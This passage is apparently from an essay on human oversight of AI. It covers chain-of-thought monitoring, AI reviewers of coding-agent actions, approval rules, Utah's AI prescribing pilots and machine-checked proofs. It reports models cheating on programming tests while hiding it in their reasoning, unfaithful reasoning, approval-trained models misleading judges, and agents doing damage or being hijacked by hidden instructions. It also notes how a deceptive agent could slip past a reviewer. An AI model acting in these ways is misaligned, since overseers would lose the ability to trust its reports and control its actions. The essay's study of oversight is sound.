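These conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/4,096. For the prover to be right more than 95% of the time, the theorem requires the prover's arguments to be stable and answerable on all but about 2 questions in a million. The computation the estimator needs may also grow with 1/η², which is about 170 billion in this case. This is an upper bound from a proof, and practical training might need far less. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem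 of an earlier version.

The theorem also uses human judgement of the smallest claims as the standard of truth, so the prover can earn its full reward for a wrong conclusion if people would misjudge those claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person may make mistakes even in a prescribed check, and that an honest model may answer a fair question poorly. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model repeatedly challenged another's answers to difficult science questions. The strong results were in chemistry and physics, where the challenger had enough knowledge to keep asking useful questions.

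### Reading the agent's working

An overseer can also read an agent's chain of thought, the long series of intermediate steps that many current models write before they answer. Models write it mainly to solve the problem, so it may reveal more than an explanation meant to win approval. Rewarding models for chains of thought that overseers like would risk turning this reasoning into another form of persuasion. For this reason, OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought itself.

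OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how well another model can predict an agent's behaviour from its chain of thought. In almost every test, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the agent's actions and answers. Agents that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor.

This leads to a tradeoff that OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. A developer can run a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons little. The smaller model is about as capable and easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. With that same computing power, the large model could reason for longer and be slightly more capable than the smaller one, but it would be harder to monitor. OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

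The tax may be higher on harder tasks, where oversight matters most. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that models' reasoning is consistently less monitorable on these tasks.

Developers also have a commercial reason to shorten reasoning, which can remove steps a monitor needs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to reverse this loss. For each problem x, their method has the model write several chains of thought, each followed by an output. If o is one of these outputs and z is the chain of thought that led to it, z scores

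log p(o | x, z) − log [average of p(o | x, zₖ)]

divided by the length of the output. Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the output, and the average runs over all the chains of thought for that problem. Suppose the model gives its output a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 on average. The score before dividing is then log 4, or about 1.4. A chain of thought that could equally well have led to any of the outputs scores 0. The training raises the scores of the least informative chains of thought, and a penalty discourages the model from giving them new private meanings.

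Anwar and colleagues first shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, which lowered its monitorability on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, as judged by another AI. Their training then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

They also trained a smaller model that had learned to cheat on programming tests without revealing this in its reasoning. Its rate of cheating fell from 86% to 27%, and the share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37%. Reasoning can become more informative either because the model reveals what it was already doing or because it switches to behaviour that is easier to describe. Either would help an overseer, but the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheating.

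### How often stated reasons are the real ones

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Researchers usually test this by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the hint's influence appears in the chain of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that it appeared only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

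*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of hints that models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training predicted its rate better than its size did, which suggests that developers can influence faithfulness. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to a user's opinion, but 35.5% of those that appealed to a wish to be consistent.

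The answer a user reads may reveal much less than the chain of thought. Using a simple keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. A keyword doesn't prove that the model admitted being influenced, since it may have mentioned the hint only to dismiss it. But OpenAI found a similar difference when it asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. A monitor learned more from the chains of thought that the models produced in response to these questions than from their replies.

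The AI may also write some of its reasoning after it has made its decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of models' internal signals, which found that models sometimes settled on an answer early and then kept writing out reasoning.

These percentages are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The tests also cover only influences that researchers planted and knew how to look for, so they don't directly measure how often models mention the complicated regularities Christiano had in mind, which a model may be unable to put into words.

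### The effects that nobody mentions

An AI proposing chloramine for Washington's water could have truthfully explained why chloramine forms fewer by-products than chlorine. The engineers could have checked every step, and a prover-verifier game would have rewarded the AI for making the steps clear. A verifier would have found no error in the explanation, even though it didn't mention that chloramine would raise lead levels in the water.

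An explanation shows the overseer only the effects and reasons that the agent mentions. The overseer may understand these thoroughly and still not know how much the explanation leaves out. OpenAI found that current models have trouble controlling what they write in their chains of thought, even when told that someone is monitoring them. At present, then, many omissions probably come from habit or from knowledge the model can't express, rather than from a choice to withhold something, but they leave the overseer just as uninformed as deliberate omissions would.

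The overseer could instead require the agent to defend the claim that its plan has no serious side effects. An omission would then make the agent's claim false, and an opponent that knew about the lead could use it to win a debate. But this is like claiming that a huge number has no factors, because a single exception refutes the claim and perhaps nobody can find it. The claim is also fragile in the sense that prover-estimator debate penalises. If the agent splits it into ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10, and with five levels an honest agent's guaranteed reward falls to one in a million. A debate set up for more robust arguments would reject many safe plans.

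Questions about particular effects are easier to settle. The engineers already had lead on their list, so they could have required the AI to explain how each proposal would affect lead levels, and why, before they would consider it. An AI that knew about the lead dioxide would then have had to disclose it or make a false statement about pipe chemistry, which an opponent could challenge and a laboratory could test. The overseer would choose which effects had to be explained and the AI would supply the knowledge, so the requirement would not have helped if nobody had thought to ask about the harm, or if the AI had known no more about lead dioxide than the engineers did.

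## Requiring a person to understand before approving

People often think they understand something better than they do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People's ratings fell after they had to write out, step by step, how the devices worked. An overseer who is satisfied with an AI's explanation may make the same mistake. A stricter version of the rule would therefore require testing the overseer's understanding before accepting the approval.

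### Teaching and quizzing the approver

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a rule of this kind as a preliminary idea in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a short talk dated 9 December 2023 and published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The AI would have to ask a person for approval before any consequential action, and the person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits before approving it. The AI might first need to teach the person the background, then give a quiz to check that the person had learned it.

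The AI would enforce this limit on itself. Somebody would still have to define which actions count as consequential. Schulman's examples were a transaction above a certain value and a decision to fire someone.

Schulman meant the approval rule to keep people in charge of important decisions, and deception was not his main worry. He assumed that developers would get their most powerful systems to do more or less what they intend, but he still expected trouble because people would have strong economic reasons to hand more and more decisions to AI, perhaps in armies and governments too. Companies run by AI would decide faster than companies run by people, and would be easier to manage because AIs don't need the same pay or motivation. He thought developers could start practising the rule immediately, since an assistant that asks before it spends money or shares a password also gives some protection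 against phishing.

If the AI is as well-meaning as Schulman assumed, the quiz is a sensible way to check whether the AI's lesson succeeded. The quiz is much weaker against an agent trained to win approval, because it covers only what its author chooses to ask. Washington's engineers could have got full marks on a quiz about chloramine's benefits and learned nothing about lead.

In a harder test, the person would give a forecast before seeing the AI's. If the engineers predicted that 500 homes would exceed the lead limit and the AI predicted 20,000, the engineers would know that one side had missed something and could refuse to go on until they found out what. This comes close to testing directly for informed oversight. But someone must think to ask about lead, and an AI trying to get the switch approved could also report 500.

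Schulman called his own idea "deeply flawed". One objection was that the rule would slow everything down, which would create a lot of pressure to get rid of it. He considered it a more serious objection that regulators, once involved, would face pressure to block things that AIs ought to be able to do. He pointed to New York, where the subways still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied for them. Every profession might similarly demand a human approver for its own work, and much of the benefit of AI would be lost.

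These objections suggest that the rule could survive in the wrong places. Competing firms would drop it where decisions are fast and valuable, while a well-organised profession could keep it where the approval adds nothing.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight, but it demands much less understanding than Schulman did. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and policing. Developers must build these systems so that the people who oversee them can properly understand their relevant capacities and limitations, notice when something goes wrong, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

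The duties in Article 14 concern the system rather than each action. An overseer must be free to reject any output, but the article does not generally require anyone to understand an output before it takes effect. A loan officer might know that a scoring system is unreliable for self-employed applicants and accept a hundred of its recommendations for other applicants without knowing the reasons for any of them.

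Article 14 comes closest to Schulman's rule in its requirements for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The two people do not have to understand how the system found the match.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a right to the person affected by an individual decision, who can use it only after the decision is made. Someone whose loan application fails because of a high-risk system's output can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, the lender has to answer, not the company that built the system. The right does not cover AI that serves as a safety component in the water supply,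 so residents of a European city could not use it to find out why if such a system recommended chloramine.

The duties in Article 14 do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as employment and credit. They will start to apply in 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

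Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not among the exceptions in the amended text reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in the postponed part of the Act, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

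Both Schulman and the European legislators assume that people who know more about an AI's reasons or limitations will judge its output better. Experiments only partly support this assumption.

In a 2023 *JAMA* study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and diagnosed the cause. Some cases included an AI's diagnosis, and some of those also included an explanation in the form of a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models, for instance by making one always favour pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older.

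| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased models' heat maps highlighted parts of the image that had no bearing on the diagnosis, so the clinicians had the information they needed to spot the bias. Seeing the heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points they had lost, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the clinicians had not known that an AI could be biased in this way.

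Fluent written explanations can do more harm. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. When the model gave supporting details for its answer, people relied on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments that compared a person working with an AI to the person alone and the AI alone. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision, as an overseer does. Providing the AI's explanation made no significant difference.

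Explanations help most when they make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with five experiments in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to solve mazes. People often accept an AI's answer because checking it seems like more effort than it's worth. In hard mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made the suggested route quick to verify. Explanations that were hard to follow did not help in the same way. Someone overseeing a new plan for a city's water usually has no such easy way to check it.

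A 2021 experiment also gives some support for making people work before they approve. Zana Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people an AI's advice on replacing ingredients in meals. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. These people accepted bad advice less often than those who simply received a recommendation with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. Schulman's quiz might also work because it requires effort, and users might want to get rid of it because of that effort.

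In most of these experiments, nobody had trained the AI to persuade the people judging it. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect of such training by training language models on human approval, then asking people to judge the models' answers within a few minutes. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems. An overseer may therefore do worse than its record with ordinary explanations suggests once an agent has learned what convinces the overseer.

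### Approval requests in coding agents

Programmers have approved AI agents' actions on a very large scale. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It used to stop and ask the user before doing anything outside the sandbox, such as connecting to a website.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that asking users to approve an agent's actions often failed to produce real oversight. Some users switched to a mode without any restrictions. Others wrote rules that approved whole classes of commands in advance. At OpenAI, a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. One user had permanently approved a command that starts another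 copy of the agent with its restrictions off. Some people who did answer the requests approved them without fully understanding the consequences, because they were tired or lacked the expertise.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its own coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. A perfect reviewer would have approved the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless, so the approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. Measuring oversight requires knowing what share of the harmful requests people refused, and neither company has published that number for ordinary users.

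In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a separate AI model judges these requests in place of the user. It considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effects of the action. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
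| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under Schulman's rule, a person who needed two minutes to understand each of the 720 requests that left the sandbox would spend 24 hours reviewing them. A ten-minute lesson and quiz for each would take three 40-hour weeks, but only half an hour for the three requests that still reach the user. Applying the rule to every request is therefore impractical, but it might be workable if an AI first picked out the few that matter.

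The person would then understand only what the AI reviewer had passed on. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of simulated cases in which an overeager agent was about to do damage, for example by deleting data or weakening security. It stopped 99.3% of certain attacks in which hidden instructions had hijacked the agent. These are good results, but about one in ten overeager actions would have gone ahead without a person hearing of it.

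Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer is not a guarantee, since testers found ways to mislead it. They also do not claim it protects against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. Such an agent could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor.

Most of this system's protection does not depend on anyone understanding individual actions. About 93% of actions ran without review because the sandbox limited what they could affect. The designers decided beforehand which kinds of effects were acceptable, and the agent could take any action within those limits.

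### Utah's list of acne treatments

A pilot programme in Utah applies the same idea to medicine. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began offering adults in the state acne prescriptions chosen by an AI, without a doctor's appointment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their faces, and the AI recommends a treatment.

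The AI can choose only from treatments that people have approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). All of them are applied to the skin, and the AI cannot treat severe acne. The company cannot widen the list on its own. Its contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), exempts it from certain licensing rules only for the services in its written proposal, and every party must sign any change to the proposal.

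Physicians check the AI's decisions less closely as the pilot goes on:

| Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| About the next 500 | Afterwards, every day |
| Everyone after that | Afterwards, a sample every week |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes an AI that reads patients' photographs and prescribes creams. Dermatologists already know what these creams do, including roughly how much harm the wrong one can cause, and that knowledge sets the limit on what the AI may do. The limit is therefore fixed before the first patient signs up, and nobody has to understand how the AI reads a photograph. If a treatment isn't working, weekly check-ins should reveal it, and the patient then moves to a human clinician.

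The first stage works like foresight approval. The later stages rely increasingly on the AI's record, which brings back "well it worked, didn't it?" as a reason for trust. That record will be short, so it could easily miss a rare harm. If the AI seriously harmed 1 patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing a case would be only about 10% among the first 100 patients and 45% among the first 600. This risk is tolerable mainly because the list already excludes the treatments most likely to cause serious harm. With a more dangerous list, 100 patients would be far too few.

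Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. Another Utah pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, sets a stricter standard. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals before the AI can advance to the next stage. An AI with a true agreement rate of 96% would pass that test only about 3% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to Nolla, because two good doctors can easily choose different acne creams but will more often agree on whether to renew an existing drug.

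### What a permitted list costs

The most obvious drawback is that the AI can't take useful actions that aren't on the list. A Utah patient who needs pills for acne must see a clinician, even if the AI would have chosen the right ones. This loss is small because clinicians are available by video at any hour, but it would be much greater in a field where no person could take over. The list also contains only actions that people have already thought of and judged, so the AI can apply known treatments faster and more cheaply but can never offer a new one. The same restriction would rule out most of what people hope to get from an AI that knows more than they do.

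An older Utah pilot shows that stricter information requirements also have drawbacks. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used an AI to process renewals of about 190 common medicines. Critics wanted the AI to consult each patient's full medical records, because it normally has access only to records of filled prescriptions. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy declined to require this. About 22% of adults in the state have no regular primary care provider, and many of them might have lost access to the service. The office also cited an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed, so turning patients away can also harm them.

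The office mainly argued that Doctronic's drug list could substitute for patients' records. The list leaves out controlled substances, injections and drugs that require routine laboratory tests. A patient's records matter most for those drugs, so the office expected that requiring records would add only modest protection for the rest.

That argument depends on the list being right, and the same memorandum contains evidence that it was not. The company had reviewed the list, and several Utah-licensed experts had then removed further drugs. But four months into the pilot, after criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and others of its type. It also proposed new checks on blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic. Outsiders with relevant knowledge caught the errors because they could read the list.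 This is an advantage over a neural network, whose permitted actions nobody can read.

The medical board wanted to go further and have the pilot suspended. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board argued that it was in the best position to judge whether a renewal meets the standard of care. The office refused, noting that physicians were still overseeing the renewals.

A list of safe actions must also specify when each action is safe, and those conditions can be much harder to write down than the actions. Renewing a prescription for apixaban, a well-understood blood thinner, is usually the right decision, but it becomes dangerous if the patient has since started taking aspirin or is about to have an operation. The office wanted the AI to ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before every renewal, and to pass the case to a physician if any answer was yes.

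Federal rules allowed utilities to disinfect water with chloramine, so an AI limited to a list of approved disinfectants could have proposed Washington's switch without breaking any rule. The list would have needed to exclude chloramine where lead pipes depended on free chlorine for their protective crust, but in 2000 nobody writing it would have known to include that condition.

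## Machine-checked proof as a substitute for understanding

A list of permitted actions excludes new ideas, but mathematicians can rely on new proofs from AIs even if they don't understand them. The AI writes its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every step. Some researchers hope to extend this to actions, so that an agent could do something new once it had proved the action safe.

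### What a proof checker checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. An author writes definitions, a statement and a proof. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the software that builds proofs is untrusted by design, because the kernel has to reject a bad proof whoever submits it.

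The motives of a proof's author therefore don't matter. An AI trained to win approval may learn to explain a false claim persuasively, but persuasion has no effect on the kernel. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the researcher David Dalrymple adds that a trusted kernel is much harder to exploit than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case. In the MONA programming experiment, copying one easy test ten times would not have helped the agent if it had needed to prove that its program sorted every list.

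Mathematicians relied on proofs they did not understand long before computers checked any. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that as a student in 1985 he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He later gave up on fully understanding some famous results and trusted their authors and other readers. With the proof checker Lean, mathematicians can place much of that trust in a program instead.

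### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A recent example concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Someone sets n on-off switches and must satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of the switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time

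2^(cn)

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written proof that the hypothesis is false, together with a Lean version, and Anthropic then released a proof of its own. OpenAI's algorithm runs in a time of roughly

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

Dividing the exponent by n gives log log n / √(log n), which tends to zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any positive c.

Two days later Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof, but "it is safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast". Another post on the same blog, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), starts from the assumption that both companies' proofs are correct. These experts relied on the result before they understood it.

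People soon came to understand the result. By the time of Fortnow's post, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each published a simpler proof, giving up the best running time to make the argument easier to follow. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result. Within four weeks, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026) outlined the argument for general readers.

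Other proofs may take much longer to understand. In November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper setting out the proof. Reading the code at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Christiano's worry that explanations would always lag behind an agent's successes applies here too, but a proof checker at least lets people rely on the result while they wait.

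### Reading the statement

Someone who relies on a checked proof still has to understand what it proves. If we ignore constants and use logarithms to base 2, the new 3-SAT algorithm only matches trying every setting when n, the number of switches, is 65,536. The ratio log log n / √(log n) doesn't fall to one half until n is about 10⁷⁷. Someone who reads only that "ETH is false" might wrongly conclude that computers can now solve large 3-SAT puzzles quickly. Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, even though 3-SAT is the standard example of a hard problem.

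The formal statement must also match the claim people have in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily the two can differ. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural-looking Lean version is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a proof of it.

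OpenAI's Lean proof about ETH gives a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but it still refutes the hypothesis. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), both companies' Lean proofs also counted steps on an idealised machine, whereas their papers gave running times for a model of an ordinary computer. Volunteers soon read both formal statements and wrote further machine-checked proofs to connect the two kinds of machine. One of them, Carlos Toledo, noted that whether Lean's definition of ETH matches the textbook's "remains a reading, not a theorem".

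That reading can be a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebra. According to the Xena blog, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because a wrong definition would probably have left some real group off the list and made the theorem false.

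A paper that accompanies a Lean proof may not explain it, either. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to rely on the theorem, provided the theorem is stated correctly. But someone who reads the paper to understand why the theorem is true may be reading an argument that no machine has checked.

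### Trusting the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. The proof was invalid because it relied on a missing check in the kernel and an unrelated mistake in a week-old version of nanoda. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

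Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concluded that independent checkers add little, since he knew of no case of one catching an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence against this. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI to search for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught every one the search found.

Developers have since tried to verify the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under heavy human supervision, and also proved that it is consistent, meaning it can never accept a proof of a contradiction. Users must still trust the official kernel, which checked that proof, and the proof's assumption that a version of set theory is consistent. They must also trust the compiler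 that turns con-leche into a working program, which could contain bugs. Another of the new kernels is a translation of con-leche into a different language, so the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

These precautions matter more when an AI writes the proofs. If developers reward an agent whenever the kernel accepts its proof, they also reward it for exploiting the kernel. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an agent try this without being told to. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, adds that mathematicians used it when they rushed to check the Riemann proof.

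### From theorems to actions

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apply the same division of labour to an AI that acts in the world. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification says which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof, or some comparable assurance, that the AI will meet the specification if the model is right. The result can be a limit on the probability of a violation:

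P(violation | world model) ≤ ε

The overseer has to understand the model and the specification, but not the actions. The agent may do anything that it can prove acceptable.

Suppose a controller has to keep the water in a tank between marks at 2 and 8 metres. Each minute it measures the level. If the level is below 5 metres, it runs a pump that adds 0.6 metres over the next minute, and otherwise it leaves the pump off. Customers draw off between 0 and 0.4 metres a minute. The model is

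next level = level + inflow − demand

If the level starts between 2 and 5 metres, it rises by 0.2 to 0.6 metres, so the next reading is between 2.2 and 5.6. If it starts between 5 and 8, it falls by at most 0.4, so the next reading is between 4.6 and 8. A reading between the marks is therefore always followed by another. The same argument applies to each new reading, so the readings stay between the marks however long the controller runs.

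An engineer can rely on this result after checking the two marks, the pump's rate, and the range of demand. If a neural network with millions of parameters replaced the controller, the engineer would have nothing more to read, but the proof would be much harder to find. For such cases, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* proposes training an AI to produce certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. In the tank example, the range from 2 to 8 metres is a simple certificate, because checking a single minute is enough.

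The proof covers only the water level, so it would still hold if Anscombe's man poisoned the tank. Water that stands for days also loses its disinfectant, and the specification doesn't forbid that. An AI searching for the provably safe controller that uses the least electricity might well find one that lets the water go stale.

A small mistake in the model could make the proof worthless. If someone entered the range of demand backwards, as at least 0.4 and at most 0, no value would fit the assumption. The checker would then accept a proof that the tank never overflows, or that it is always empty, because a claim about every value that fits is trivially true when no value does.

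### ARIA's programme

The largest public effort to build these tools is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple started it, and Nora Ammann now directs it. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

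In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems, because ordinary models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, because rapid progress had shown that high-risk AI would become openly available. A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can use an equally powerful AI without one. Ammann also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

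The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and on general tools for modelling and proof. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight security projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Work continues on the first round of physical applications, including a project on supply chains for medicines. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Software is a sensible place to start because people designed its parts and wrote down what most of them should do. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software withstood test attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But models of software leave things out too. Security proofs usually ignored how long each step of a program took, and in 2018 researchers announced Spectre, an attack that uses small timing differences to read secret data.

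### Effects outside the model

Modelling people is far harder than modelling software. Nobody can write down reliable equations for how a city's residents will react to a new policy, or how a market will respond when thousands of agents start trading in it. However small ε is, the real chance of a violation could be as high as

ε + P(the model is wrong in a way that matters)

If there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, a proof that limits the risk to one in a million still only limits the overall risk to about 5%.

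Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model only has to cover the effects relevant to the specification, and that where there is uncertainty it can allow for more than will really happen. The tank model treats demand this way, so nobody has to predict when people will shower. The verifier can also work with a set of models. Ammann would add a monitor that checks whether what happens is within what the model allows, and a backup controller for when it isn't.

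These replies would have helped in Washington only if the model used in the proof had allowed for what engineers didn't know about lead pipes. Suppose an AI had needed to prove that chloramine would keep lead within the federal limit. If its model had reflected what most water engineers believed in 2000, it might have found a valid proof, and children would still have drunk the lead. No proof would have been possible if the model had allowed the crust in the pipes to dissolve at any rate the evidence had not ruled out. The switch to chloramine would then have been blocked until somebody tested old pipes. This is an advantage over requiring an explanation, which can leave out what nobody knows.

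However, someone has to decide what the model should treat as unknown. If it had treated everything about the pipes as unknown, the AI could not have proved that chlorine was safe either. A monitor would have detected the high lead readings of 2002, but only after people had begun to drink the water.

The specification may also leave out something important, as any list of harms can. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and wants tools that help people audit both by showing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The programme also studies how the people affected could help decide which risks are acceptable.

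An overseer can justify spending months on a specification that will govern millions of actions, and outsiders can read it, as they read Utah's list of medicines. But a missing harm is hard to discover from the proofs, because leaving it out of the specification makes the proof easier. The classification of finite simple groups was different in this respect, since the theorem would have been impossible to prove if its list had left out a group.

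AI can help people look for omissions, but it may then be writing or auditing the rules it has to follow. ARIA's approach assumes people can use AI for this without trusting it blindly. Ammann lists as an open question how much that depends on whether the AI is aligned.

### Only what people can specify

An agent that must supply a proof can still use plans that people cannot follow. It could write an encryption program by any method, however strange, provided it proved that the program met its specification. The work of writing proofs used to severely limit this approach. The original proof for seL4, the small operating-system core used in the helicopter tests, took about 20 person-years and covered 8,700 lines of code. AI is quickly removing that limit, and Anthropic's models have already produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

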